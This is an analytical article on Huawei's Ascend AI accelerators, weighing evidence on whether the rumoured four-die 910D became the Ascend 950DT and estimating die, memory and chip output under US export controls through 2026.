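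Even a small allocation of wafers can produce many chips, however. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips. At 80 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, a year at that rate gives about 2 million working dies, enough for a million 910Cs or half a million four-die packages before assembly losses. Patel and colleagues similarly forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If either estimate is right, the supply of dies was not Huawei's tightest constraint that year.

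Competition for those wafers has grown since. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited output a more immediate problem for China than chip design. New capacity is planned, but much of it is small or uncertain. According to The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that three new plants would serve Huawei, but Huawei denied planning plants of its own. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, aimed to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

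### The dies that TSMC made

The forecasts for SMIC are hard to reconcile with the parts found in Huawei's chips. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, the teardown firm TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, the intermediary that Reuters' sources also named. A later TechInsights teardown of the 910C again found TSMC dies, along with older memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Both memory makers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls.

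Patel and colleagues estimated the stockpile at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The analyst Lennart Heim estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested. If Huawei had saved all 2.9 million for the 910D, it could have made 725,000 four-die packages. But Huawei was already using the dies in the chips it sold, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the rest to run out within nine months.

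McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC may have made the vast majority of 910B and 910C dies, and SMIC few or none. The teardowns are consistent with that, but they cover only a few chips. Because a chip on sale in 2025 may contain a die made a year or more earlier, the teardowns are also better evidence of Huawei's past supply than of SMIC's current output.

The stockpile would have solved the 910D's yield problem for a while, because these dies already existed. But each four-die package would still have used the dies for two 910Cs, which Huawei could sell immediately and assemble with less risk.

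### Memory is the tighter limit

China's stock of HBM was also mostly foreign. The US announced controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that gap, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total stockpile from all suppliers at 13 million:

- At 8 stacks per 910C: 13 million ÷ 8 = 1.6 million packages
- At 16 stacks per four-die package: 13 million ÷ 16 = about 810,000 packages

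Not all of it went to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes 80% did, which would cut the second figure to 650,000. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues described how some memory kept arriving after the ban inside packages with a cheap, unrelated chip, and Chinese companies could then unsolder the memory.

Domestic HBM production was too small to replace the stockpile. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main HBM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for some 250,000 910Cs or 125,000 packages with sixteen stacks each. They thought China's supply of compute dies could have supported more than 5 million 910Cs that year. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which suggests that Chinese officials saw memory as the more urgent shortage.

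In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI also concludes that HBM is the binding limit. It estimates that the remaining stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 could support about 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would exhaust the stockpile. The same memory would fill only about 215,000 sixteen-stack packages. SMIC's production lines are crowded, but Huawei is its largest 7 nm customer and could still run out of memory before wafers, even if wafers are scarce for fifteen competing chipmakers.

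### Estimates of total output

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire also cites a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and uses 800,000 as a deliberately high assumption. But Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, and called the 200,000 figure far too low. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

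McGuire attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work. This looks like a mix-up of years, because their September report gives about 300,000 for 2026, assuming no smuggling. The official estimate may also have covered only chips with dies made in China, while the higher estimates include those with dies made by TSMC. About 800,000 seems the better estimate of the chips Huawei could deliver in 2025, as it also agrees with the Journal's figure for planned deliveries.

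Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, half of them with a slower type of memory instead of HBM. Together they would match the peak computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia would ship that year. Switching to four-die packages would mean fewer chips and, at best, the same total computing power, so the number of chips would be a poor measure of China's progress.

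### When a larger package could still pay off

The argument does not cover cases where dies and memory are unequally scarce. Suppose Huawei has 2 million dies but only 4 million memory stacks. With two dies and eight stacks per package, it can make 500,000 packages, leaving a million dies unused. With four dies per package, it can make the same number of packages and use every die, doubling total peak arithmetic. The 910D's memory is unknown, so Huawei may have planned something like this. The lower memory bandwidth per die would matter least when processing prompts, which takes more arithmetic for each byte read from memory. Epoch AI considers a similar shift towards less memory per unit of computing power, and warns that it could make SMIC's wafers the bottleneck.

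Putting four dies in each package could also reduce network traffic. Large models run on many chips, and data moves more slowly between packages than within one. Epoch AI puts the network link at about 400 GB/s for each 910C, compared with 900 GB/s for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Huawei has more reason than Nvidia to keep traffic inside the package. Huawei's 384-chip system needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip. If it were rebuilt as 192 four-die packages with 18 transceivers each, it would need half as many, but each die would have half the bandwidth outside the package.

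Each die in a four-die package would have to do about 11% more useful work to make up for the assembly losses in the example above, or 25% more if only 64% of packages survive assembly. That is conceivable for some jobs, since Huawei's engineers gained a similar amount on prompt processing by overlapping communication with calculation. However, they made that gain in software, on existing two-die packages.

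China's plentiful electricity helps less. According to Patel and colleagues, the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid. That makes a power-hungry 910D tolerable, but it does not supply more dies or memory. Huawei can turn spare electricity into more computing power only by running each die at a higher clock speed, which is easier in a two-die package because there is less heat to remove.

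## Whether the 910D became the Ascend 950DT

On 18 September 2025 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced release dates for four future AI chips at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Huawei had previously kept such dates secret. The Ascend 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth quarter, the 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028. He said computing power would double with each generation. Xu did not mention the 910D, but said that Huawei still had "other chips in the works".

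That leaves three possibilities:

- Huawei renamed the 910D, and it is the chip now called the 950DT.
- The 910D was a separate design, and Huawei dropped it.
- The 910D was a separate design, and Huawei is still working on it without having announced it.

Renaming has the most evidence behind it, although that evidence concerns the name more than the silicon.

### The Ascend 920

Press reports in April and July 2025 also mentioned an Ascend 920. According to the April reports, it had more than 900 TFLOPS in BF16 and 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Like the 910D, the 920 is not on Huawei's roadmap, and BIS did not list it with the 910D.

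The 920 may have been an early name for the 950. Its reported bandwidth exactly matches the figure Xu later announced for the 950DT. The reported speed fits less well, since the fastest 950DT reaches only 547 TFLOPS in BF16. But a slower version reaches 919 TFLOPS in FP8, and a reporter could have confused the two formats. This is a guess, and it doesn't connect the 920 with the four-die package, so it is safer to treat the 920 and the 910D as separate names.

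### Bloomberg's report of 30 September 2025

Bloomberg Law published *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025) twelve days after the speech, and Gulf News reprinted it in full. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said Huawei planned to introduce a successor to the 910C in late 2026, "originally dubbed the 910D by the industry". They said it would have four dies in a package and that Huawei was aiming for 100,000 units. Immediately afterwards, Bloomberg noted that Huawei had announced a late-2026 release for the 950DT, but it did not say outright that the two were the same chip. Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

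The phrase "by the industry" could mean that suppliers and customers coined the name "910D". They had no official name to use until the speech, so they may have used "910D" to mean little more than "whatever comes after the 910C". If so, Huawei did not have to rename anything, which would explain why its roadmap has no 910D.

Bloomberg's production figures for 2026 add up:

- 910C: 600,000 packages × 2 dies = 1.2 million dies
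- Successor: 100,000 packages × 4 dies = 400,000 dies
- Total: 1.6 million dies, the same as the total Bloomberg gave

Someone may have derived one of these numbers from the others, so the match does not independently confirm the four dies. But the figures for 2025 are also plausible. Huawei expected to have about 300,000 910Cs that year, which would use 600,000 of its "up to 1 million" dies. If the rest went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have had a total of 700,000 chips. The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, according to *华为“韬定律”新进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

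However, Bloomberg's sources divided the 1.6 million dies planned for 2026 between only two types of chips, leaving none for the 950PR. Huawei had just announced the 950PR for early 2026, well before the 950DT, and Epoch AI expects the company to make 750,000 of them that year, which would take 1.5 million compute dies. The sources were probably describing an older plan, or one that covered only part of the Ascend line. If the plan was older, the four-die successor in it could have been a different design from the 950DT, and Bloomberg's reporters may have connected the two because the dates matched.

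### What is inside the Ascend 950

The 950PR and 950DT use the same dies. Tom's Hardware lists them as differing only in memory and launch date. Huawei made two versions because processing a prompt (prefill) depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while generating the answer (decode) depends more on memory bandwidth. During decode, the chip has to reread the model's data for every piece of text it generates.

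Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and gives it cheap memory of its own design, called HiBL 1.0. Epoch AI suspects this memory is closer to the low-power memory in phones and laptops than to true HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. The 950DT is for decode and training, and has much faster memory, called HiZQ 2.0.

Huawei's architecture white paper, *昇腾 950 NPU 架构白皮书*, puts two compute dies and two I/O dies in each package. It lists several versions with different numbers of active matrix cores:

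| Version | Matrix cores | BF16 | FP8 | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, faster version | 32 | 486 TFLOPS | 919 TFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT, top version | 36 | 547 TFLOPS | 1,034 TFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 950 SuperPoD | probably 32 | 486 TFLOPS | 919 TFLOPS | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 950DT in the Atlas 650E server | probably 28 | 425 TFLOPS | 804 TFLOPS | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |

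The speeds in the last two rows are totals for whole machines divided by the number of chips. Huawei's product pages list 31.1 PFLOPS in BF16 for a 64-chip cabinet of the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of many linked chips, and 3.40 PFLOPS for the Atlas 650E, an ordinary server with eight. That works out to 486 and 425 TFLOPS per chip, which match slower versions in the white paper. The results also support the white paper's figure for the top version, because scaling the server chip's speed from 28 cores to 36 gives 425 ÷ 28 × 36 = 546 TFLOPS.

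Neither machine uses the top version of the chip. Their chips have 11% to 22% less BF16 speed than the headline figure and a third less memory.

### Comparing the two designs

The Journal's sources said that the 910D joined more dies than its predecessors. The 950DT does too if I/O dies count, since it has four dies in all. Someone who heard "four dies" from a packaging supplier could easily have thought all four were compute dies. But Bloomberg's figures imply two dies for the 910C, which is the number of its compute dies. Counted the same way, the 950DT also has two.

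The 950DT has two compute dies, each smaller than a 910B die, so it is certainly not four 910B dies in one package. It has about 800 mm² of compute silicon, compared with 1,330 mm² in a 910C and 2,660 mm² in a package with four 910B dies. Small dies yield better, which would have been a good reason to abandon a package with four large ones.

Some parts of the chip's architecture are newer than others. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a paper on generating low-level code for Ascend chips, describes the 950 as sharing its basic matrix operations with the 910B. Speed per matrix core has also hardly changed, at 15.2 TFLOPS in the 950DT (547 ÷ 36) and 15.7 in the 910C (752 ÷ 48). The 950DT is about 30% slower than the 910C in BF16 mainly because it has 36 matrix cores instead of 48.

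In the older chips' vector units, one instruction processes a whole block of values. The 950's vector units can also run many small threads that each work on their own data, as Nvidia's chips do, which suits data scattered around memory. The 950 can fetch data in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, and it has circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that the 910C lacks. Its two compute dies also share a 128 MB cache, which the hardware keeps consistent between them, so software has less reason to treat them as separate chips.

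The 910D could have become the 950DT even though Huawei expected 910D samples in May 2025 and the 950DT was not due until the end of 2026. Epoch AI reports that the 950PR, which uses the same compute die as the 950DT, was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. Samples of that die must therefore have existed in 2025, quite possibly by the summer. Epoch AI thinks the 950DT came later than the 950PR because Huawei was waiting for Chinese factories to make enough HBM.

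The manufacturing process makes such an early date harder to believe. Epoch AI says SMIC makes the 950's compute dies on N+3, so samples in May would have come about half a year before the first N+3 phone chip. But test chips routinely come months before products, so the date is still possible.

The 950DT also matches the Journal's account of a chip less power-efficient than the H100, but almost any Ascend chip would. Huawei rates the Atlas 650E server at up to 14.5 kW, which works out to 0.23 TFLOPS per watt in BF16. Eight H100s draw up to 5.6 kW and deliver 7.9 PFLOPS. Even if the rest of an H100 server drew as much power as its eight chips, the server would deliver 0.7 TFLOPS per watt.

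Performance is the hardest mismatch to explain. Huawei reportedly hoped the 910D would beat the H100. Four 910B-class dies could have done so in peak BF16, but the 950DT falls far short of the H100 on that measure. Either the Journal's source was wrong about the target, Huawei had another measure in mind, or the 910D reported in April 2025 was a different chip from the 950DT.

By autumn 2025, people in the industry who said "910D" probably meant the 950DT. It is much less certain that the samples Huawei was expecting in May contained 950 dies, and the odds are perhaps close to even.

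### What would be left of the H100 target

If the 910D and the 950DT are the same chip, Huawei missed the reported target for arithmetic speed by almost half. The top 950DT has 55% of the H100's dense speed in BF16 (547 against 989 teraflops) and 52% in FP8 (1,034 against 1,979). Huawei's totals include the vector units, so comparing only the matrix circuits would put the BF16 figure closer to 50%.

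The 950DT does beat the H100 on memory, with 1.8 times the capacity (144 GB) and 1.2 times the bandwidth (4 TB/s). It could therefore be up to a fifth faster in decode if its software were equally good. The 96 GB version keeps the bandwidth advantage and still has more memory than an 80 GB H100.

Huawei could also make a narrower claim based on MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which the top version reaches 2,007 TFLOPS. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers, so its fastest comparable figure is 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8. The 950DT is therefore very slightly ahead for models that tolerate such low precision, which is easier to achieve when running a model than when training one.

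If Huawei did give up on beating the H100 chip for chip, it could link more chips together instead. Xu said that a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 8,192 950DTs and that each chip would have 2 TB/s of bandwidth to the others, 2.5 times as much as a 910C. He claimed the system would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times as much computing power. By those figures, each Huawei processor would have 12% of the computing power of one of Nvidia's (6.7 ÷ 56.8). The research firm Bernstein gave a lower estimate, that a 950 would offer 6% of the performance of Nvidia's VR200 superchip, according to Bloomberg's story in Gulf News.

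Huawei's product page gives the Atlas 950 SuperPoD a maximum of 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number in the speech. Huawei may still release the larger system, but until it does, customers cannot make up for a slow chip by connecting more than 1,024 of them in one SuperPoD.

### If the 910D was a different chip

The shortage of dies gave Huawei a motive to drop a separate four-die 910D and use the dies in 910Cs instead. This explanation also accounts for the 950DT's modest speed without assuming that the Journal's source was wrong. However, it lacks direct evidence and requires Bloomberg's sources to have applied an old nickname to a new chip, which is quite plausible.

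The idea that Huawei is still developing the 910D rests mostly on Xu's remark about other chips. That remark could refer to almost anything, including small processors like the Ascend 310 of 2018, which Xu mentioned in the same speech. A more specific Bloomberg report cited a person with direct knowledge, who said Huawei was exploring a revamped Ascend chip beyond the announced models, possibly powerful enough for major clients to train AI models on. The chip would use a further improved version of SMIC's 7 nm process, and technical problems could delay it until 2027 or later.

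That chip probably isn't the 910D, though its purpose sounds similar. Bloomberg described it separately from the successor that the industry had called the 910D. Huawei was still only exploring the chip in September 2025, four months after it had expected 910D samples. The chip also depended on a more advanced production line than the 910 family did, whereas a four-die 910D was appealing because it could use existing dies.

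### Where the chips stood by December 2026

The 950PR came out on time. Huawei began selling the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with the slower 28-core version, on 20 March 2026.

The 950DT's progress is harder to follow because Huawei has mostly talked about systems rather than the chip. WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) gave the expected month in its headline. Huawei first showed a working Atlas 950 SuperPoD in public on 17 July, according to *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026), a report from an AI conference in Shanghai. On 1 September, *国产AI芯片加速替代 昇腾950DT量产在即* (中财网, 2026), a short item on an investors' site, still described mass production of the 950DT as imminent.

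On 17 September David Wang, by then rotating chairman, said that 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the speech. Those systems use the 950DT, so Huawei must have been delivering the chip by then, slightly ahead of its fourth-quarter date. Huawei did not say how many chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 320,000, about three times the target of 100,000 that Bloomberg reported for the chip once called the 910D.

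Some coverage overstated the size of the launch. The summary at the top of 华尔街见闻's article attributes more than 1,000 deployed SuperPoDs to the 950. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) and 杨 both give that number for the 910C. They are surely right, since Huawei had already reported more than 750 of the 910C systems in July, when it had only just begun showing the 950 system.

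Wang also revised the roadmap:

| Chip | Date given in September 2025 | Date given in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 960DT | not listed separately; 960 series in Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 |
| 960PR | not listed separately; 960 series in Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| 980 | not mentioned | 2029 |

According to 杨, the 960 chips will be "ready" (就绪) by those dates, which may not mean customers can buy them. Neither 杨's account nor Huawei's pages for its 950DT machines mention the 910D.

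The 960 may finally rival the H100, as the 910D was reportedly meant to. Wang announced a system of 4,096 chips with 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) in FP8. That is 1.95 PFLOPS per chip, almost exactly the H100's dense speed. If BF16 speed also doubles from the 950DT's 547 TFLOPS, the 960 will be about a tenth faster than the H100 in that format.

The 960 may have four compute dies. In 2025 Xu promised that it would have twice the 950's computing power, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and number of interconnect ports, which is what Huawei would get by putting two 950s in one package. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process, so most of the extra speed has to come from larger dies or more of them. Huawei could have chosen larger dies, but it would then lose some of the yield it gained by shrinking them for the 950.
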